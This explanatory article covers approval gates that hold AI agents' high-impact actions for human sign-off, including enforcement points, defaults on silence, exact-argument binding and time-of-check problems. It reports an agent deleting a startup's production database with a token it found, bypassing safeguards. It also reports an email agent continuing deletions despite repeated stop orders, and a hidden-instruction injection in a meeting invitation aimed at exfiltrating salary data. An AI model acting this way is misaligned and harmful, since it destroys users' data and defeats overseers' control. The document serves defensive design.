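# Human approval gates for high-impact actions by AI agents: design, delay and accountability

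## What is an approval gate?

An approval gate is a checkpoint that blocks an action by an AI agent until an authorised person approves it. Organisations use these gates for actions such as deleting a database, sending a payment or changing who has access to a system. Banks, armed forces and the teams that run large computer systems have long required one person to authorise what another is about to do. Approval gates for agents apply the same practice to requests that come from software.

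An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking a series of actions in other software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides the work between three parts. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program (the harness) passes it on or holds it back, and the outside system changes. The proposal is usually a tool call, a single request to another program that names an operation and its exact arguments. Some tool calls only read information. Others, called write operations, change something outside the agent, for example by editing data, moving money, changing permissions, altering a running system or sending a message. A write operation is a high-impact action if getting it wrong would cause harm that is large, hard to undo or borne by other people.

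Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its cloud storage bill. The agent lists the company's storage volumes, which are virtual disks, and finds one that no server has accessed for sixty days. It concludes that the volume is unused and prepares a tool call to delete it. Listing the volumes was a read operation, but deleting this one would be a write operation, and a high-impact one if the finance team opens that disk once a quarter. The tool call consists of a delete command and the volume's identifier, so it looks the same whether the disk is empty or holds the only copy of the accounts.

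Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. An agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token (a password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the live data. According to Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token was valid and the programming interface ran the deletion at once, as it would have for any script. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane, of PocketOS, emphasized the systems around the model more than the model's decision, because a single call could wipe a volume and its backups without any confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

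### Three conditions

A checkpoint counts as an approval gate if it meets three conditions:

- the action has not yet happened;
- the action cannot happen without a decision;
- an identified person with authority over the matter makes that decision.

In the storage example, the harness would have to stop the delete call before it reaches the storage provider and keep it exactly as the agent wrote it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for company software that works this way. The system saves the tool's name, its arguments and a risk assessment, sends a request to the designated approvers, and suspends the call. After approval it runs the saved version, so the arguments cannot change between when a person reads them and when the call runs.

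An approval gate requires a human decision that the agent cannot bypass. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, but the agent called an older programming interface that had no such delay. A gate therefore has to cover every route to an action, and closing the unguarded routes is a separate engineering problem.

An approval gate requires an identified person with authority to approve the action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes approval as separating an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. Whoever answers the prompt must hold some of that authority. The employee who gave the storage agent its task may have none over the finance team's disk. Zhu and Cai likewise distinguish the party who delegates a task, the operator who may approve steps on that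 party's behalf, and the people whom the result affects, who may have delegated nothing.

A small coding detail can also prevent a gate from identifying the approver. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows developers how to pause a call before the tool runs and how to log who decided, when and why. But its sample approval button passes the fixed word "admin" as the approver's identity. If a developer copied the button unchanged, the pause would work, but the log would list "admin" as the approver every time.

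An automated reviewer, software that allows or blocks actions in a person's place, does not meet this condition, however accurate it is. It may be the better choice for some actions, but it is a different control and leaves unclear who made the decision.

### Permission, consent, monitoring and later review

Most agent products combine approval with other controls, and the terms for them overlap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen let users approve or reject individual operations as they came up, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write general policies. These counts do not show how often users leave the features switched on.

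Access permissions determine what an agent can do at all. Railway's tokens range in scope from a whole account to a single project. The PocketOS agent had found an account-wide token, and a narrower one might have put the production volume out of its reach. But the agent in the storage example, whose job is to remove unused volumes, must be able to delete some volumes, and no permission setting can identify which ones the finance team still needs. An approval gate lets a person make that judgement about a specific action when it arises.

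A consent screen at the start of a session resembles a gate because a person reads something and agrees to it, but at that point the person has no particular action, such as a deletion, to consider. In Railway's newer connection for agents, users choose in the browser which projects the agent may enter, and the agent then works with a predefined set of tools. This rules out operations that are not in the set, but it does not stop an agent from using a permitted operation on the wrong object. Abdelwahab's conclusion that the fixed tool set prevents an agent from going rogue is therefore too strong.

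The "always allow" button in many coding agents turns an approval gate into a consent screen partway through the work, because approving one command also approves every later command of the same kind. Wang and colleagues observe that these clicks only widen an agent's permissions, and that none of the products they examined had a principled way to narrow those permissions again.

Under monitoring, by contrast, the agent's action goes ahead unless the person watching interrupts. Many experienced users prefer this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users moved from approving each step towards automatic approval, but interrupted more often when something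 looked wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention for a long editing job whose mistakes show up gradually, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose data disappeared in nine seconds. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

In review after the fact, which comes later still, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), describes this as a common pattern alongside approval before execution. The survey also describes escalation triggers, where an agent runs freely until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, then halts and asks. Such a trigger is a rule for when a gate should close, and the halt itself can meet all three conditions.

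Reviewing an action afterward is useful only to the extent that its effects can be repaired, and people disagree about what can be repaired. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts sending an email in a middle tier, where the agent proceeds and the user is notified and can undo the action. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) count message delivery among the events after which a checkpoint comes too late. Shi and DiFranzo are right about most email, because the sender cannot take back information the recipient has already read.

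### Two hard cases

Some approval prompts let the action proceed if nobody answers in time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* instead allows either ending the operation or continuing to hold it. Cloudflare's example waits up to seven days for an answer on an expense claim, then stops with an error, with a note to escalate to a manager. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* offers a looser set of choices, including proceeding with a "safe default".

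Whether a prompt works as an approval gate depends on what the agent does when nobody answers. If the storage agent makes a backup copy of the volume and leaves the original alone, the gate has worked, because the deletion did not happen. If the agent deletes the volume by default, the prompt was a notice with a period for objections. The person who configured silence to mean yes made a standing rule, which is a decision in advance about a class of actions. Standing rules can be useful, but nobody decided about this volume, so a log that lists the sleeping engineer as the approver would be false.

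The other hard case is a request that arrives after the irreversible step. Suppose the storage agent first erases the volume's contents, which its harness treats as routine maintenance, and then asks permission to remove the empty volume from the account. The software waits for an answer, but the data is already gone, so the engineer decides only whether the empty volume stays in the account. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment, a delivered message or a changed record "records consent too late".

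A description of a gate therefore has to name the event it guards. Railway now holds every volume deletion for 48 hours, including deletions made through its API. If Railway then destroys the data unless someone objects, this is an undo window. If a person had to confirm the destruction, that step would have an approval gate, but the volume would already have been out of use for two days.

Outsiders often cannot tell where a product's checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. The placement of checkpoints was clear in 6, the handling of tool calls in 40, and monitoring records in 37. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative. A control missing from a public document may also still exist in the product.

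### Older forms of the same idea

The best-known precedent for approval gates is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody may work alone on certain tasks and each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. Banks apply a similar rule to payments. One employee enters the payment, and the banking software holds it until a different employee releases it. Auditors call this separation of duties, and it is meant to prevent fraud as much as to catch typing errors.

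Software operations also uses approval gates for changes to live systems. Under ITIL, guidance on running computer services that the British government began to publish in the late 1980s, an engineer who wants to change a live system describes the change, its risks and how to reverse it, and a manager or a change advisory board must approve it first. The guidance came to recognise standard changes, which are approved in advance because they are routine and low-risk, and emergency changes, which take a faster route. Standing rules and emergency overrides in agent systems closely resemble these two categories.

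The analogy is weaker than it looks because in all these practices one person checks another, and the person who asks can explain the request and may lose a job over it. With an agent, the approver is often the same person who assigned the task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a system for running scientific computations has an agent propose a step and the agent's own user confirm it, with no second person involved. Abdelwahab adds that someone who types a command knows the reason for it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of a task, which can drift. The approver therefore has to check the reason as well as the command. Whether a second human approver helps is a separate empirical question.

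### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The older practices assumed that requests would arrive only as fast as people could make them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, so five sessions in a day would produce about 200 actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, which would include whether to delete a volume or archive it. Over the same period, the share of sessions devoted to operating software, including deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%.

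Those sessions had a person at the keyboard, but larger jobs may not. In November 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* described a project in which more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system. If each agent had sent one approval request a day, people would have had to answer more than 8,000. Other agents work slowly, with long waits between steps. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods.

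### Three aims that can conflict

People install approval gates to prevent harm, but they also want the agent's work to keep moving and somebody to be answerable for what it does. The familiar conflict is between safety and speed, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as a dilemma. Too few prompts let irreversible damage through, while too many cause approval fatigue, in which users approve by reflex. More gates can therefore slow the work without making it safer.

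In the default setting of *PegasusAI Studio*, the agent can edit files inside the user's own project folders without confirmation. Writes elsewhere in the user's home directory always need confirmation, because some files there control the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computing job also always needs confirmation. Under *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent can carry on with other tasks while one call is suspended, so a pending deletion need not stop the rest of a storage clean-up.

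Making someone answerable can conflict with a gate's other aims. A company that wants a name beside every deletion will gate harmless deletions too, and the added requests draw attention away from the dangerous ones. A company that hands the decision to an automated reviewer may get faster and perhaps better answers, but no individual will have made the decision. Recording a name is also only part of accountability. Shi and DiFranzo, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, hold that being accountable means answering to a body that can question, judge and demand correction, and they treat the log as evidence for that process. The finance team that lost its quarterly accounts would want to know who approved the deletion and whether that person could have known the disk was in use.

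## How does a gate stop an action until someone approves it?

A model only proposes tool calls and other software carries them out, so a gate can stop a call before it runs. The gate blocks unapproved calls at a place in the software called the enforcement point. If a call can bypass that point, it can run without approval, even if the system has an approval button and sends notifications.

### The life of one request

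Suppose the storage agent proposes to delete a volume. Its call names the delete operation and the volume's identifier. A gate would handle the call roughly like this:

```
when the agent proposes call C:
    if no rule requires approval for C: run C and stop

    R = save(new request number, C with its exact arguments,
             current version of the target, deadline)
    suspend C and notify the approver
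    wait for a decision on R until the deadline

    no decision:  log "timed out"; do not run C
    refuse:       log "refused";   do not run C
    approve:
        if the approval is too old:
            log "timed out"; do not run C
        if the target or the rules differ from those saved in R:
            log "changed"; do not run C; open a new request
        otherwise:
            mark R as used; run the saved C once
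            log "approved" and the result
```

Current toolkits for building agents supply parts of this sequence and leave the rest to the developer. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the Agents SDK handles approval. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition written in code. The toolkit checks the condition when a call is about to run. If the call needs approval and has no stored decision, it does not run. At the end of the agent's turn, the whole run pauses and returns a list of the calls awaiting a decision. The list includes calls from sub-agents, so an agent cannot avoid the gate by handing the deletion to a sub-agent.

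The condition that triggers approval needs to be chosen carefully. In one of OpenAI's samples, an email tool requires approval only if the subject line contains the word "spam". The model writes the subject line, so its wording determines whether a person reviews the message. A condition based on the recipient's address would be harder to evade by accident.

An approver may take days to answer, and the server may restart in the meantime. OpenAI's toolkit can convert the paused run to text, which the developer stores in a database and reloads after the decision. For agents that write and run their own code, Cloudflare's software records the pending operation and its arguments, then stops the code. After approval, it restarts the same code from the beginning, but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them. It then runs the approved call when the code reaches it.

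A gate may have to notify people more than once. Cloudflare's expense example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. With OpenAI's toolkit, an approver can answer some requests and leave others open, and the calls they have decided then continue. This can cause errors when calls depend on each other. If the storage agent proposes to copy a volume to an archive and then delete it, an approver who approves only the second request could let the deletion run before the copy exists. The developer has to combine such calls into one request or enforce their order.

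When an approver rejects an action, OpenAI's toolkit sends the model a message, which can include the approver's reason. The agent may then propose something better, such as archiving the volume instead of deleting it. It may also look for another way to delete the volume, so the gate has to cover those ways too.

The log should include requests that never led to an action. Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions, so a developer who copies it has no value to record for a request that timed out.

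### When nobody answers

If no one responds to a request for an irreversible action, the gate should refuse it. This is safer because the agent can request a wrongly blocked deletion again later, but wrongly deleted data can't be recovered.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *D* the cost of postponing a harmless one. If no approver responds, running the action makes sense only if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. Suppose keeping an unused volume costs $40 a month, and losing the quarterly accounts would cost $400,000. Deleting the volume after a month without a response would make sense only if the chance that it holds the accounts were below about 1 in 10,000. An agent that has inferred from access records that a volume is unused can rarely justify that much confidence.

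Silence is also ambiguous, because the approver may have read the request and had no objection, or may have been asleep. People are most likely to miss requests at night and during holidays, when they are also least likely to notice any damage. If silence counted as approval, an attacker who controlled the agent could make requests at those times.

Refusing by default causes harm when the action is urgent, for example when an agent tries to shut off a server that is leaking customer data. These cases need an on-call approver or an emergency override, which is a recorded way to act without the usual approval. Often the agent can also take a reversible step while it waits, such as disconnecting the server without erasing it.

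The same default should apply when the gate malfunctions, because nobody has approved anything if the notification fails or the saved request is missing. Code that Railway published before the PocketOS incident had the opposite default. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* includes a function that schedules a volume's deletion for later if it receives a delay setting, a user and a change number. If any of these is missing, the function deletes the volume immediately and irreversibly. Abdelwahab does not connect this function to the agent's later request.

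### Where to put the gate

Developers can put a check in four places, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Place | What it can take into account | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's prompt | The whole conversation, as long as the model still has it | Any call the model makes despite the instruction |
| Software that runs the agent | Tool, arguments and the task so far | Actions by scripts or programs outside that software |
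| Proxy between agent and service | Every call that passes through the proxy | Direct connections to the service |
| The service's own interface | Every request to that service, if all its interfaces apply the check | The purpose of the task, and actions on other services |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the trade-off that produces the pattern in the table. A check close to the data has more power to block an action but less information about the task than a check close to the model.

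An approval gate can be an instruction in the agent's prompt, but the agent may lose that instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), gave the agent OpenClaw access to her email. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the process.

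The agent began deleting mail. A screenshot shows that Yue told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Compaction may not be the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something. Either way, the agent could delete mail the whole time, and the only safeguard was a text instruction to wait. Her orders to stop had the same weakness, because the model had to interpret them too. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could have made the same suggestions without being able to delete anything.

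Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce approval, because the model may not follow it and no independent program can refuse the tool call. Prompts still have some value, and they treat the model as a first filter, citing training methods that make models propose fewer unauthorised actions.

The software that runs the agent can enforce the gate. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt do not change what it allows. The program first checks the rules that deny a tool call, then those that require approval, then those that allow the call. The first match decides, so a broad permission cannot override a specific ban. Developers who build their own agents on this software can add hooks, which are small programs that run before a tool call. A hook can refuse a call, but a hook that returns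 "allow" does not bypass the rules that deny calls or require approval.

These rules apply to a command before it starts. A rule can match an instruction to run a script called "cleanup" without any information about which files the script will delete. An operating-system sandbox, which restricts what programs on the machine can reach, covers part of this gap. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code users, the sandbox's file limits apply to shell commands and any processes they start. They do not cover the agent's built-in file reader, so an organisation that wants to keep an agent away from a file of passwords needs both a sandbox limit and a permission rule. A sandbox on the user's machine also cannot determine whether anyone approved a particular payment.

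A **proxy** is a separate program that receives the agent's calls and forwards them to a service. Many proxies use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents discover and call tools. Under the July 2026 version of the standard, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, and client software "SHOULD" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and display the inputs first. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can comply with the protocol without ever asking anyone for approval.

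The protocol also lets a service label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project suggests that client software might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted service and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Because services write their own labels, a malicious or careless developer could mark a deletion tool as read-only. The standard therefore requires clients to treat labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted service.

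Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that does not depend on those labels. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input format, and classifies what the tool can do, such as delete or spend. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy forwards the call, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the user's rule for that category. The proxy also asks the user if a rule is missing or the model is unsure of its classification.

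Yan tested the classifier on 100 tools not used to tune it. The classifier matched human annotators' full set of action labels for 69% of the tools and the main action for 90%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. Still, if the classifier is confident but wrong, a dangerous call can go through without anyone being asked to approve it. The proxy also classifies tools and ignores the arguments of individual calls, so if one tool could delete both a scratch file and a production database, the proxy would treat the two deletions alike.

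Even a perfect classifier would not help with calls that never reach the proxy. An agent with a command line and a valid token can contact the service directly.

A gate can be built into the service's own interface, where it applies to deletion requests from any program. But the service often receives only a valid credential and an operation, so it can't determine whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent initiated it. Many automated scripts also depend on immediate answers, so requiring a click for every deletion would break customers' nightly clean-up jobs.

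Surapani and colleagues trace one request through several of these places. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden sentence asking the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the assistant proposes the email. A check on the tool call can detect the outside recipient, but not that the instruction came from an invitation. A proxy in front of the email service has only a valid token and an outside address, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. The agent's own software could connect the email to the invitation if it tracks where content came from. Only the email service can guarantee a refusal when a call bypasses that software. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, which is sensible for high-impact actions, although each layer adds rules that someone has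 to maintain.

### Tying an approval to one action

A gate can stop every call and still let the wrong one run after approval. If an engineer approves "delete the unused volume" and the agent fills in the identifier afterwards, the engineer has not approved the choice of volume. The gate must tie the approval to the tool and its exact arguments. One method is to compute a short fingerprint of the saved call and compare it with the fingerprint of the call about to run, since any change to the arguments produces a different fingerprint. *Agent-First Tool API* avoids the comparison by running the saved copy.

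In the Model Context Protocol, for example, a call's arguments could change after a person approves them. A service can respond to a call by requesting more input. The agent's client software then sends the call and its arguments again, along with the user's answer and a block of saved state. A service that uses this exchange for approvals must check that the second set of arguments matches the set the person approved. It must also protect the saved state against tampering, because it passes through the client.

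Convenience settings such as "always allow" let one approval cover later actions too. In OpenAI's toolkit, the setting lasts for the rest of a run, even if the developer saves the run and reloads it several days later.

An approval should also have its own expiry, separate from the deadline for answering the request. If an engineer approves a deletion within an hour but the task then stalls for a month, the deletion runs on a month-old judgement. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call may be valid as the first step of a task and invalid as the fiftieth. They also warn that asking again too often causes fatigue and encourages people to give broad, lasting permissions. Approval for a payment may expire within minutes, while approval for a planned migration may need to last a whole weekend.

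The software can also change during a long wait. OpenAI recommends that developers who update their agents store a version number with each paused run and keep the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one. Otherwise, new code might interpret an old request differently.

Each approval should work only once. Suppose an agent sends an approved payment and the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again and the old approval still works, the company may pay twice. The gate can prevent this by attaching to the approval a unique number that the bank checks before it pays. Message numbers in the Model Context Protocol cannot serve this purpose, because the protocol requires a new one when the client repeats a call after supplying input.

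If the gate marks an approval as used before it runs a payment, a crash between the two steps may leave the payment unsent. If it marks the approval afterwards, a crash may lead to a second payment. For payments and deletions, marking the approval first is usually safer, because a person can check what happened and approve a new request.

Finally, the approver must use credentials that the agent does not hold, or the agent could approve its own request. Cloudflare's sample approval function takes a request number and an approver's name from the program that calls it, so the developer has to add a check that the caller is that person. In the protocol's form-based exchange, the agent's own client software reports a user's consent by sending the service the word "accept". The service has to rely on that software to send it only when a person has pressed the button.

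Cloudflare also describes a version in which the user opens a separate web page, for example to authorise a payment. The approver can sign in to the service directly on that page. This can still fail if the link arrives by email and the agent can read the inbox, unless the page also requires something the agent can't access, such as a code from the approver's phone.

For the same reason, only the gate should hold the credential that performs the action. If the storage agent also holds a token that can delete volumes, it can delete them without approval.

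### If the target changes before the action runs

An approval can meet all these conditions and still release a harmful action. Suppose the storage agent asks on Monday to delete a volume. An engineer confirms that nobody is using it and approves. On Tuesday the finance team attaches the volume to a server to prepare its quarterly accounts. On Wednesday the agent's task resumes. The identifier is the one the engineer approved, the approval has not expired, and the call runs only once, so the gate lets the agent delete the volume even though the finance team is now using it.

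An action's target can change between the approval request and the action, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. When the gate opens a request, it records the target's state, such as its version number or time of last use, and checks it again immediately before the action. If the state has changed, the approval lapses and the approver gets a new request. A description such as "the oldest backup" may also refer to a different file on Wednesday than it did on Monday, so the gate should save the file's permanent identifier.

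For this check, the developer needs a new reading that does not come from the log. In Cloudflare's replay method, the restarted code takes the results of its earlier calls from the log. If one of those calls checked whether anyone was using the volume, the code will get Monday's result again.

Even then, the finance team could attach the volume in the moment between the check and the deletion. The service can prevent this by combining the two steps into one operation that deletes the volume only if its version has not changed. If the service does not offer such an operation, the gate can first lock the volume so that nobody can attach it, then check and delete it.

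Some values change too often for an exact match. In a travel example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent finds a flight for $847 and has authority to spend up to $1,500. Airfares can change within minutes, so an agent limited to exactly $847 might never complete a booking. The approver can instead approve a named flight with a maximum price, provided the approver sees that maximum. In the same example, a user who cancels the trip midway also withdraws the agent's authority to pay, so the final check must confirm that the task is still authorized as well as that the price is within the limit.

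### How the PocketOS deletion got through

According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the PocketOS agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane, the founder, did not know it could also delete volumes.

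Railway accepts part of the blame for this. Abdelwahab writes that the token creation process did not make the narrower choices obvious, and that the easiest path gave access to the whole account. A customer can limit a project token to one environment, such as the staging area where developers test changes. The agent later produced text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A staging token could not have reached the production volume, so that guess would have been harmless.

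The agent needed only one web request, containing the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's identifier.

A token in a file was enough to avoid the 48-hour delay and the other checks that the same deletion would have met on Railway's dashboard. A person making a destructive change there had to be an administrator and, if the account used two-factor authentication, enter a second code. Railway also emailed the administrators, who could cancel the deletion during the delay.

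Controls elsewhere gave little protection. In its explanation afterwards, the agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Even so, following this rule would not have stopped a web request to a hosting company, because the rule covered only git. Railway's newer connection for agents, a Model Context Protocol server, made no difference because the agent did not use it. A prompt from the coding tool before the command ran might have stopped it, if the person reading had recognised the identifier as the production volume's.

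Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed both the volume and its backups, because Railway stored them together, and that more than 30 hours later PocketOS still did not know whether the data could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, but that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). The deletion turned out to be reversible, but a gate could not have relied on that because the customer had no way to know it in advance.

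Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the older programming interface that the agent had used, and it announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. It also delays deleting the backups. Because the delay is in the service, it applies to every program that uses the interface. Customers' scripts still get an immediate response.

The result is an undo window, not an approval gate. The changelog lists no administrator check or second code for requests made with a token. A customer that wants an approval gate on production deletions can build one by giving the agent only a staging token and keeping the production token in a separate program that asks a person for approval before using it.

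## Which actions should need approval?

Many products decide which actions need approval by the type of command. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for approval of every shell command, Manus of every terminal command, and ChatGPT Actions of every call to an outside service. Such rules are simple to enforce, but listing a folder and erasing it are both shell commands, so users are asked to approve many harmless actions.

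### Five criteria

Published schemes for sorting actions mostly use five criteria: whether someone can reverse the action, how much it can affect (its blast radius), whether it reaches other people, how sensitive the data is, and whether the user asked for it.

Reversibility is usually the most important criterion. For an early agent that used a web browser, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) sorted actions by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse them. OpenAI required confirmation for purchases, emails and deletions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on automation for models that build, defend and test software, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversal has to begin in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot undo a wrong deletion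 it notices after 60.

The damage a tool call can do depends on its arguments as well as on the tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts an office assistant's calls into four tiers, and two calls to the same tool can fall into different tiers. A delete command with a filter might remove ten records, while the same command without a filter removes them all. Calls are harder to sort when an agent works through a screen. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a mouse click means little by itself but can confirm a destructive operation. A gate for such an agent has to account for which button the agent is about to press.

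An action that reaches other people affects someone who may never have agreed to the agent's work. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, saving an unsent draft, adding a private calendar entry and renaming a file in the user's own workspace count as low-impact. Sending an email to an outsider, sharing a file externally or moving a meeting and notifying the guests belongs in a higher tier. An agent can also harm the user's colleagues. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

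Reading data can be risky if the data is sensitive. Yan records data sensitivity separately from the type of action, because reading a bank record exposes financial information even though it changes nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates a fully autonomous read-only agent as less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But it adds that the read-only agent's authority over data can raise its risk materially. Asking for approval before every read would overwhelm the user, so it is often better to require approval for the later step that could send the data elsewhere, or to give the agent no access to the data.

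How harmful an action is and whether the user asked for it are separate questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a model to grade flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had requested the action.

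Requests are often vaguer than the actions that follow them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, the request was for read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's automated reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

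### Forbid, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* turns criteria like these into a sequence. The harness blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, runs anything on a list of low-risk ones and sends the rest, including actions nobody anticipated, to a person. The order matters when rules overlap. Under this sequence, a broad rule allowing all database commands would let a deletion run without a prompt, whereas under Claude Code's order, a rule requiring approval for deletions would override the broad rule.

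A company might sort some common actions like this:

| | Allow | Ask | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Read ordinary records; edit a temporary copy | Delete production rows; change the structure of a live table | Erase production data together with its backups |
| Payments | Draft a payment | Pay a new supplier | Pay an account whose details the agent itself changed |
| Messages | Save a draft | Email a customer | Send passwords or secret keys outside the company |
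| Access rights | List who has access | Give a named employee read-only access | Widen the agent's own permissions |

A company may occasionally need to take some of the forbidden actions, but a person should then carry them out without the agent. Anthropic, for example, puts sending code or secrets to an outside destination in a "hard deny" category. A user who wants to send them must leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

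Changes to access rights deserve more caution than their immediate effects suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* arranges actions in twelve classes, ending with those that expand what agents can do, such as creating sub-agents or granting credentials to another agent. An administrator can revoke a mistaken grant in seconds, but by then the agent may have used it.

Some actions cannot wait for a person to approve them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If the reviewer needs longer, the organisation cannot require approval for each action and must either automate the action or prevent the agent from taking it.

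Convenience settings can gradually move actions from "ask" to "allow". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from a user who always approves web searches and stop asking about them. This is reasonable for searches, but 200 approved payments in a row are weak evidence about the next supplier and may show only that the user has stopped reading the requests. *PegasusAI Studio* avoids part of this problem by asking for confirmation of computing jobs even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

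According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, coarse categories of action block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classification a burden to maintain.

Rules about single actions also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

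Payments can add up in the same way. An agent that may pay up to $1,000 without approval could make a hundred payments of $900. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. A daily cap on total spending is a simple remedy for payments, but limiting accumulated data requires software that tracks which files the agent built from which sources.

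### How accurately can software sort tools?

An agent connected to many services may have hundreds of tools, and someone or something has to assign each one to a category. Yan's language-model classifier matched human annotators on the main action for 90% of unseen tools, on effects beyond the user's own environment for 86.9%, and on data sensitivity for 77.8%. The three annotators had agreed closely with one another, so unclear categories probably do not explain most of the errors.

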